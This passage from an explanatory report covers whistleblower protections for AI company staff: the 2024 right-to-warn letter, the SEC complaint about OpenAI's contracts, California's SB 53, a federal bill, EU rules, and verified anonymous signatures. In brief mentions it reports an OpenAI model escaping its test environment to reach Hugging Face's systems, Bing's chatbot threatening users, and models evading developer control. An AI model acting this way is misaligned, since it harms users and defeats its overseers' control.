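Kokotajlo told Roose that the current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. They had more to lose than the people who had left, including their salaries and any unvested equity. They also had a recent example to worry about, because OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, that spring. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises a podcast interview in which Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo about weak security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing it. When the company later dismissed him, it cited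 a leak of information, but he said someone also told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. This is his own account, but a colleague deciding whether to sign a letter would still have noticed that he had taken his concern to the company's own directors, which is about as cautious as a disclosure can be.

Most of the former staff could give their names because OpenAI had just released them from their promises not to criticise it. Two withheld their names for reasons that are not public. They may have had friends at the company or hoped to work with it again, but money could also have been a reason. Mowshowitz quotes a CNBC report that in at least two tender offers OpenAI let former employees sell no more than $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current ones. The company could also buy back a former employee's equity at any time for what it called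 fair market value. Some of the release emails were also oddly worded, with one version saying only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, a former employee who later led the AI testing group METR, pointed out that her original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so she was unsure what legal force the email had.

Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his present or past employers and had signed partly to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Signing was therefore much less risky for him than it would have been for an OpenAI employee.

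These signers asked for changes to their own contracts and for protection from punishment at work, whereas the Maven signers had objected to what Google sold. The current employees among them therefore had a much stronger claim to protection under US labour law. But cases under that law were slow and the remedies small, so it was a poor safeguard for someone with a large sum in unvested equity.

The letter does not explain how the organisers checked that the unnamed signers held the jobs it lists, so readers had to trust the seven people who gave their names. This weakness was limited because the anonymous signers were not asking anyone to believe secret information. Their signatures added evidence that some people still at OpenAI shared the concerns of those who had resigned, although four employees are too few to show how widely their colleagues agreed.

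Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. They lent authority to the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, much as the outside academics had supported Google's staff in 2018, but they could not confirm how OpenAI treated its employees.

### What the signers asked for

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them, and none to tell the public. Until governments oversee the industry effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold it to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover many of these risks because they focus on illegal activity. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who represented the signers without pay and had also advised Frances Haugen, made the same argument to Roose.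 The signers therefore asked companies to commit to four principles that would give employees protections the law did not.

Under the letter's first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticizing it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay. OpenAI had already agreed to most of this for its own former staff, but the signers wanted the same commitment from every company developing advanced AI.

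Under the second principle, companies would give current and former employees a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" means that staff could check that nobody can trace them, rather than having to take the company's word for it as they do with an ordinary hotline.

Under the third, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise risks with the public as well as those three recipients, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

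The fourth principle, which caused most of the argument, asks companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that employees should not release such information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. A company that agreed would have given up its usual remedies for such leaks.

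Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called the proposal "obviously crazy" in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He supported some whistleblower protection but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they liked on their own judgement. He argued that AI companies had always let employees speak publicly about their fears of catastrophe, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He thought that if safety researchers broke that trust, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would lose the chance to prevent mistakes before a launch.

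Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with the prediction about meetings. She wrote that colleagues brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the product, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Saunders and Ziegler defended the principle. As Mowshowitz summarises their position, they mainly wanted companies to build a reporting process that works, and companies have little reason to build one unless failing to do so has bad consequences for them. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim and endorsed the first three principles, but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate over leaks would be believable, and preferred that people in a true emergency break the rules and accept the consequences.

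Achiam overstated the case when he wrote of disclosure at will, since the signers had set conditions, but those conditions were loose. The signers did not define an adequate process or say who would decide that one had failed, and they said no such process existed when they published the letter. A company that adopted the principle immediately would have had to tolerate public disclosures until it built such a process. This may have been the clause's purpose, as Saunders and Ziegler suggest, and it also explains why a company would be reluctant to sign.

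### The complaint about missing detail

Casey Newton of Platformer wrote on the day the letter was published that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. He found only one specific complaint, which Kokotajlo had made to the *Times* and Microsoft denied. He also objected that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. He predicted that readers would read their existing views about AI safety into the letter. Newton preferred a 165-page paper about the future of AI that Aschenbrenner published the same day under his own name.

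Newton was right about the text. The letter mentions broad confidentiality agreements and past retaliation "across the industry", but otherwise gives no event, date, product or executive that a reader could look up. All nine of its notes cite public statements by AI companies, governments, scientists and campaigners about the dangers of AI. These statements support the claim that the risks are serious, but not that a particular company was handling them badly.

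The signers wrote in the letter that confidentiality agreements blocked them from saying more, as Newton acknowledged. Hilton explained more fully in his own post that employees who found their company had broken one of its safety commitments had nobody to tell except the company. If they went public, they could be fired and sued for damages. Until shortly before, the contracts that OpenAI staff signed on joining had also threatened their vested equity if they were fired for cause, which included breach of confidentiality.

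OpenAI's concession in May had removed only the non-disparagement terms. As Barnes pointed out, confidentiality agreements still barred any criticism based on what a person had seen inside the company. Former employees could now call OpenAI reckless, but they still risked a lawsuit if they described an internal incident to prove it. A critic who asks them for evidence is asking them to take the legal risk that their letter was about.

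Even so, confidentiality does not explain all of the vagueness. Nanda said he had no incident to report. The signers could have discussed OpenAI's exit agreements in detail without revealing anything, since Vox had already published them. They left the company's name out of the body of the letter and wrote about the whole industry, probably because they wanted every AI company to adopt the principles and because two of them came from Google DeepMind. A request for a right to speak doesn't logically need an example of something left unsaid, though one would have made it more persuasive.

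Individual signers made up for some of this by giving interviews. Kokotajlo told Roose that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can. Readers sometimes confused his words with the group's. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman that the signers had announced in the open letter that they had lost confidence "that OpenAI will behave responsibly" (U.S. Senate, 2024). That phrase comes from the email in which Kokotajlo told his team he was leaving, and does not appear in the open letter.

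Speaking under his own name also exposed Kokotajlo to questions about his outlook. Roose reported that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, and that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios. A reader who found the 70% estimate absurd might wrongly dismiss his claims about ordinary events at work, which other people could check.

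### Claims made under a name

Kokotajlo told Roose that in late 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board learned of the test after reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users but did nothing to stop a wider launch.

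Kokotajlo's claim was second-hand, and Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, saying the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Newton treated the denial as a reason to consider the allegations weak. But Microsoft later conceded, as Warren and Trahan noted in August, that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's prior approval. Kokotajlo had named a country, a product and a safety body, so the company eventually had to give a factual answer.

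On 22 August Kokotajlo and Saunders cited the incident again in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders, urging the state to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They said GPT-4 had been deployed in India "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They also cited a major security breach, Bing's chatbot threatening users, the threat to their own equity, the departure of leading safety researchers, and the dismissal of a colleague "in part for raising concerns about security practices", with a link to an article about Aschenbrenner.

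The August letter is much more specific than the June one, though it discloses no documents. It links each charge to a news report or a public post, which also helped its two signers avoid breaching their confidentiality agreements. As a result, the letter adds little independent evidence. For the Indian test, it cites the *Times* article that had itself relied on Kokotajlo, so the real corroboration is Microsoft's admission.

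Its wording also leaves unclear who broke the rules. In June Kokotajlo had blamed Microsoft for skipping the approval and the joint board for letting it pass. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* describes a later investigation, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, which found that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. This makes OpenAI look less responsible for the launch, but it does not help the company's reputation for oversight. Altman reportedly failed to mention the test at a board meeting, and Hilton, another signer of the June letter, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

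A few days after the August letter, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. The Fortune article names eight of those who had left, besides the two leaders of the company's main team for controlling future AI. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was presumably relying partly on friends for the count, and he could not say why each person had resigned. He also acknowledged that some of those who stayed were doing similar work on other teams. OpenAI's statement to Fortune did not dispute the figures.

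Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, gave the most serious account of a specific weakness when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods OpenAI's systems had flaws that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get past access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the team responsible for controlling future AI had struggled to get the resources it needed and no longer existed.

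Saunders did not date the flaws or describe them technically, so an outsider could not have tested the claim, though OpenAI or a Senate investigator with the power to demand records could have. He had seen the security flaws himself on the job, but he presented his view that AGI might arrive in as little as three years as a forecast. He ended by asking for the same things as the letter, a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it, and he attached the letter's text to his testimony. California has since passed some protection for AI staff, though not through SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later that month.

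### An anonymous complaint about contract wording

While the signers were arguing for new rights, one or more OpenAI insiders filed a complaint with the SEC in June 2024, claiming that the company had broken an existing rule. Their lawyers sent a seven-page letter to the agency's chairman on 1 July. Senator Charles Grassley's office gave the letter to the press, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) revealed it on 13 July. The public still does not know who complained or how many people did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) notes that the lawyers wrote of "one or more" whistleblowers. Some of them may also have signed the right-to-warn letter, but there is no public evidence that they did.

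The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 as part of its whistleblower programme. Part (a) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones, so it applied to OpenAI, which was privately held.

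The lawyers accused OpenAI of four breaches:

- Its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential, although they contained the alleged violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

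Each of these claims concerns the wording of the contracts. The SEC could check them by comparing the contracts, which the whistleblowers had supplied, with the rule. It did not need to know who had sent them or whether that person was honest, bitter or senior enough to understand the company, so anonymity did very little to reduce the complaint's credibility. Anonymity was also more secure than usual, because OpenAI had given its standard agreements to large numbers of employees and a copy revealed little about its source.

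Rule 21F-17 also weakened OpenAI's repeated defence that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, because a threat alone can violate the rule. The SEC brought its first case of this kind in 2015 against KBR, an engineering contractor that had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' permission. The SEC penalised KBR even though it knew of nobody the clause had silenced and KBR agreed to change the wording. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from going to the SEC.

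OpenAI told the *Post* that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the *Post* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. One of the whistleblowers, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told the paper that the contracts had sent a message that the company did not want employees talking to federal regulators.

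The complaint was narrower than the letter. Even if the SEC accepted all of it, OpenAI would have to let staff report securities violations to the government, but an employee worried about a dangerous but lawful model would be no better protected than before. Haugen's lawyers had used securities law to make harm to users a matter for the SEC. The OpenAI complaint was simpler because the contracts themselves were the alleged violation, so nobody had to prove anything about the safety of AI.

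### How OpenAI responded

On the day of the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It did not accept or reject any of the four principles. OpenAI gave Fortune almost the same statement in August, in reply to Kokotajlo's figures on departing safety staff. Google declined to comment.

OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Both existed before the letter, though press reports that mention them alongside it can make them look like concessions. OpenAI later told a group of senators that it had introduced the hotline in March.

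| OpenAI's step | When | Principle it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous integrity hotline | March 2024 | Second, in part |
| Release of most former staff from non-disparagement terms | 22–23 May | First |
| Safety and Security Committee | Late May | None directly |
| *Right-to-warn letter appears* | *4 June* | |
| Follow-up message to staff and revised documents | July | First |

The hotline met only part of the second principle. It let staff raise AI safety concerns anonymously, but only within the company. The signers had asked for a process that also reached regulators and an independent body. In August, Warren and Trahan asked Altman how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it.

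In July, OpenAI sent employees a second message about the non-disparagement terms and updated the relevant documents. On 31 July it told the senators that it had voided those terms for all current and former employees, apparently without the exception for mutual agreements that it had announced in May. It also said that its employee handbook banned retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any national, federal, state or local government agency.

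The letter may have contributed to some of these changes by keeping the subject in the news and giving former employees a reason to organise. Lessig told Gazetteer SF soon afterwards that he was representing 15 of them, up from ten a week earlier, and was considering a lawsuit. But the July changes match the SEC complaint more closely. A sentence telling staff that they may report to government agencies addresses the alleged violation of Rule 21F-17 almost exactly, while the right-to-warn signers had asked for much more. Newspapers had also reported the complaint by then, and five senators had written to Altman on 22 July.

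Grassley (2024) cited both the letter and the complaint when he wrote to Altman on 1 August, but his requests drew mainly on the complaint. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of employees who had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation. He did not ask whether OpenAI would accept the four principles.

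## New whistleblower laws for AI company staff

The right-to-warn signers asked AI companies for promises because the law did not protect most of the concerns they wanted to raise. Since then, California has passed a whistleblower statute for AI staff, the EU has extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act, and six US senators have proposed a federal law. These measures offer considerable protection to an insider who takes specific information to an official, but almost none to one who signs a general letter.

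### Dangers that break no law

Smith (2026) explains in a guide for employees that California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to almost every employer in the state and protects reports of violations of almost any law. But it protects only employees who reasonably believe that the conduct they report is illegal, so it does not cover reports about AI models that are dangerous but lawful.

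Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body. The separate statute for federal government staff protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

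Legislators can close this gap by protecting reports of danger even when no law has been broken. They can also turn safety promises into legal duties, so that staff can report a broken promise as a violation. The federal bill would protect reports of danger, and California both protects such reports and makes safety promises legally binding. The EU protects only reports of breaches, but its AI Act created many new legal duties for companies.

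### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower provisions cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. Safety researchers, like the three whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, are the most likely to qualify. A product engineer who happens to see an alarming test result may not qualify, and the definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

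A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
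- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The tester in LawAI's biological weapon example would now have a good claim. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in would have a weaker one. The model's behaviour fits the definition, but such a break-in would rarely cause $1 billion of damage, so the employee would need good reason to think something far worse could follow. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so Google staff could not have used it to object to lawful military uses of Gemini.

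Covered employees can report dangers that meet SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise as too high. They can also report any violation of the law's own safety rules, however small the danger. These rules forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Jacob Hilton had complained that staff had nobody outside the company to tell about a broken safety commitment. They can now tell the state's attorney general if the commitment is in the published framework. But companies write their own frameworks, and a vague one contains few commitments that staff could report as broken.

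Under California's SB 53, protection depends on who receives the report. The statute lists the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and any other covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, the public, or California's Office of Emergency Services, although it has that office collect reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. "A federal authority" might include Congress, but the statute does not name Congress.

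The ban on retaliation does not require employees to give their names, so someone who reports anonymously to the attorney general keeps the same protection if the company later identifies them. Companies above the $500 million threshold must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must give the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

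SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" internal reporting process, which is less than the right-to-warn signers wanted. An employee can use that process on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause", so an honest employee with weak grounds could have a right to report but no protection from retaliation.

If the company punishes a covered employee, the burden of proof favours the employee, who must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge has to consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal.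 Temporary relief could matter more to someone who has just lost a job than a final judgment that may take years.

The financial penalties for retaliation are small. SB 53 lets the court award legal fees and leaves other remedies to existing law. Under section 1102.5, an employer that retaliates owes damages and a civil penalty of $10,000, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million are for breaking the safety rules and do not apply to retaliation.

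Section 1102.5 also covers staff outside SB 53's definition. An engineer who tells the attorney general that the company has ignored its published framework is reporting a breach of law, and so is protected even without belonging to a safety team. The same engineer is not protected for reporting a danger that involves no broken rule.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless considered SB 53 a step forward, partly because it makes companies tell staff about their rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, was harsher, arguing that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Safety testers gained a lot, so "illusion" is too strong for them, but it is closer to the truth for everyone else. Outsiders have little evidence yet of how the law works in practice.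 The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year from January 2027.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Charles Grassley and five other US senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect far more people. It covers current and former employees and contractors in any role, and it sets no minimum for company revenue or model size.

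The bill would protect reports of a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers would not have to show that 50 people might be hurt. William Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's security flaws closely matches the security provision. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that insiders would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill does require their belief to be reasonable as well as sincere.

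The bill protects reports to the attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member or committee of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act on the problem. As in California, it does not cover disclosures to the press or the public, and it does not distinguish between named and anonymous reports. A general letter giving an opinion about the industry would probably not be protected, even if its signers sent it to Congress, because the bill protects "providing information" about a violation or security lapse.

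An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. Employees who win would get their jobs back, double their lost pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights or force them into private arbitration.

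Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), the bill's most detailed critics, also support it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they object mainly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would need to establish both a danger and a poor response to it, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But even that could be hard to show, because junior staff often cannot see what managers have done about a problem, and deleting the phrase would do little harm.

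Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44–57% in equity. Courts have not settled whether double back pay includes unvested shares, so an employee could win and still lose much of their promised pay. Daniel Kokotajlo's shares had already vested, and they think the bill probably covers vested shares.

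Another of their amendments would extend the bill to staff of outside organisations that test AI models. They may learn that a company has hidden a bad result, but they often work under a partnership with the developer rather than as its employees or contractors. The gap may affect more people in future. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 California passed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors, and six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to external audits.

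Gitau and colleagues would also ban contracts that discourage reporting, even if nobody enforces them. They take the idea from the SEC rule behind the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements.

Their boldest proposal is to protect some public disclosures, which they acknowledge would be new in the US. The protection would apply when other reporting has failed, when the danger is imminent, or when employees reasonably believe that reporting would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence. It would not cover classified information. The retaliation condition is broad, since most people who consider going to the press could claim to fear retaliation.

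The bill had not become law by autumn 2026. It was still in committee in June, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues reported. Talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

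Even campaigners for AI regulation did not make whistleblower protection a priority. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for Congress to act, but listed whistleblower protection among further measures that deserved attention rather than among their minimum demands.

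Congress could also weaken the protection that AI staff already have. A Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so whether its whistleblower provisions would survive depends on the federal bill's final wording.

### The European rules

The EU applied its 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act instead of writing a separate whistleblower law for AI. It did this in Article 87 of the act, a single sentence reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. Protection against retaliation for reporting these breaches began on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Some AI staff had protection earlier because the Directive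 already covered subjects such as data protection and product safety, as the law firm Kinstellar notes.

The Directive protects employees, contractors and suppliers who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. Reporting a danger is not enough on its own. But since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an insider who thinks a company is releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can often describe this as a breach. Staff who work on "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, are in a weaker position because a company cannot breach a duty before it applies. An amendment that took effect in the summer of 2026 changed the deadlines for the duties for these systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into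 force, amending the AI Act*.

Insiders can report within the company or go straight to an authority. They can report concerns about general-purpose models through an online tool run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The tool accepts anonymous reports with supporting documents, and insiders can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office acknowledges a report within seven working days and gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

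The Directive addresses anonymity much more clearly than either American text. Each country can decide whether its authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports, but Article 6 expressly protects people who report or go public anonymously and are later identified. Once they show that they made the disclosure and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had a proper reason.

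Article 15 of the Directive also protects some public statements. Insiders can go public if they have reported to an authority, with or without reporting inside the company first, and nobody takes appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation, or that the authority would fail to deal with the breach, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. Gitau and colleagues' proposal for the US is very similar. A general letter still falls outside these rules because its signers disclose no information about a breach.

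These rights have practical limits. The Directive works through national laws, and some countries may be slow to apply the change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the act. Most staff at the leading AI companies work outside the EU, including Google DeepMind's staff in London. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European law would probably not stop a Californian employer from firing them.

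### Three employees under each law

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chris work for a large AI company in San Francisco. Its tests show that a new model can attack the software that controls power grids without human help, and the company plans to release the model within weeks. Ana, who ran the tests, confidentially sends the records to the US Justice Department. Ben, who works on another team, signs a public letter under his own name saying that AI companies are moving too fast and need stronger oversight. Chris signs the same letter anonymously, but the company later finds out who he is and dismisses all three.

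The European column below assumes that they work in the company's Paris office and that Ana sends her records to the AI Office.

| Employee | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: test records to an authority | Protected | Probably protected | Protected if she reasonably believes the company is breaching the AI Act |
| Ben: named on a general public letter | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
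| Chris: unnamed on the same letter, later identified | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Ana has the strongest case under SB 53 because her job is to assess the risk, an attack on a power grid could easily cause $1 billion of damage, and the Justice Department is a federal authority. If she worked in product engineering instead, she would have to rely on section 1102.5 and show that she reasonably believed the company was breaking a law, such as SB 53's requirement to follow its own framework. Under the federal bill, her job would not matter, but the company could argue that it responded appropriately by adding a filter to the model.

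Sending the records creates a further problem for Ana, because federal trade secret immunity may not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. She would be safer if she also explained which legal duty she thought the company was breaking and sent only the records that supported her report.

Ben might have no protection under these laws even if he is right about everything. If he sent the letter to Congress, it would reach a recipient on the federal bill's list, but it would still contain no information about a particular danger. If he and his colleagues described the grid tests in the letter and sent it to Congress, each of them might have a claim under the bill. The bill would not protect them for publishing the same text, and the company could say it had dismissed them for publishing it. In Paris, a public letter about the tests might qualify as a warning of imminent danger because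 the release was only weeks away.

Withholding his name does not change Chris's legal protection. It only delayed his dismissal. If he had sent Ana's records to an authority anonymously, the American laws would protect him on the same terms as Ana, but he would need evidence that the company knew or suspected what he had done. In Paris, he would benefit from the presumption of retaliation once he had shown that the anonymous report was his.

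Ben and Chris could still try other laws. In California, they could argue that the letter was a joint protest over working conditions, which US labour law protects, though a letter about the pace of AI development doesn't fit that description well. They would be better off in Paris because French employers generally need a real and serious reason to dismiss anyone, whistleblower or not.

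## The 2026 letters with verified anonymous signatures

Employees who sign a general letter about their company have little legal protection, so many prefer to sign anonymously. Anonymous signatures are hard to trust, because anyone can type "Anonymous, Google employee" into a web form. The 2024 right-to-warn letter had six unnamed signers and included no explanation of how the organisers knew they were real. In 2026, two much larger letters combined named signatures with verified anonymous ones, meaning that someone checked where each unnamed signer worked before counting them.

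### Checking a name and then deleting it

*We Will Not Be Divided* appeared in late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic had, and to rule out domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. They thought the Pentagon was using each company's fear that its rival would agree first. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes them as writing that the tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

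On this reasoning, the number of signatures mattered mainly because it showed staff at Google and OpenAI that people at the other company agreed with them. A real signature serves that purpose nearly as well without a name, but a fake one undermines it.

Signers had to show that they worked for one of the two companies, with a work email address or other proof of employment. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the organisers did not work for Google or OpenAI and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. One organiser reviewed the submissions, so signers gave their names to someone outside their employer's control. For those who wanted to stay anonymous, the organiser published only a line such as "Anonymous, verified current employee" and deleted their personal data within 24 hours.

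*Sign the Declaration*, the sign-up page for the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement by mathematicians about AI, describes a simple email check. The site emails each signer a single-use link that expires after 20 minutes. Signers who use an academic address get a badge that shows the university's domain but not the address, which the organisers delete after a short period of moderation. The Leiden signatures are public, but the same check can support anonymous ones. It proves only that someone with access to a mailbox at that domain clicked the link. That person may not be a permanent employee, since contractors and interns often have company addresses, and may know nothing about the subject of the letter.

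Reporters also had to rely on the organisers for verification. Axios attributed the verification claim to the letter, while Engadget stated as fact that all the signers were verified employees.

### Where the checks can fail

*We Will Not Be Divided* carried a false signature, as its organisers admitted. One known error among several hundred signatures is a good record, but others may have gone unnoticed. An impostor who signs anonymously is harder to detect than one who uses a real engineer's name, because anonymous entries look alike, while the engineer or a colleague may spot the name on the list. Checking the named signers against their public profiles would therefore provide little evidence that the anonymous signatures are genuine, since a forger would choose to sign anonymously.

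Deleting personal data makes it harder to find duplicate signatures. If someone signs with a work email address and sends a photograph of a staff badge the following week, the organiser no longer has the first record to compare with the second. One remedy is to keep a hash of each address, a scrambled string that is always the same for a given address and is hard to turn back into it. But an employer with a staff directory could hash every address in it and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this only while the organiser keeps the key secret.

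Signers have to trust that the organiser deletes their data, that no copy survives in a backup, and that nobody obtains it through hacking or a court order during the first day. Readers have to trust that the organiser counted honestly. Neither group can check, so the arrangement falls short of the "verifiably anonymous" channels that the right-to-warn signers wanted. A cryptographic method called a ring signature comes closer, because it proves that some member of a group signed without revealing which one. But it requires every member to have a published cryptographic key, and a company has no obvious reason to issue keys that its staff could use to sign protests against it.

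The employer may also have records that the organiser cannot delete. A verification message to a work address passes through the company's mail system, which can log the sender, the recipient and the time. Visiting the letter's website on a work laptop can also leave a record. An employee who sends proof of employment from a personal phone avoids most of these records, but the organiser learns more from a badge or payslip than from an email address.

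If the company identifies and dismisses an unnamed signer, deletion can hurt the signer's case, because they would need to show that they had signed and the organiser could no longer confirm it.

### What Google and OpenAI did

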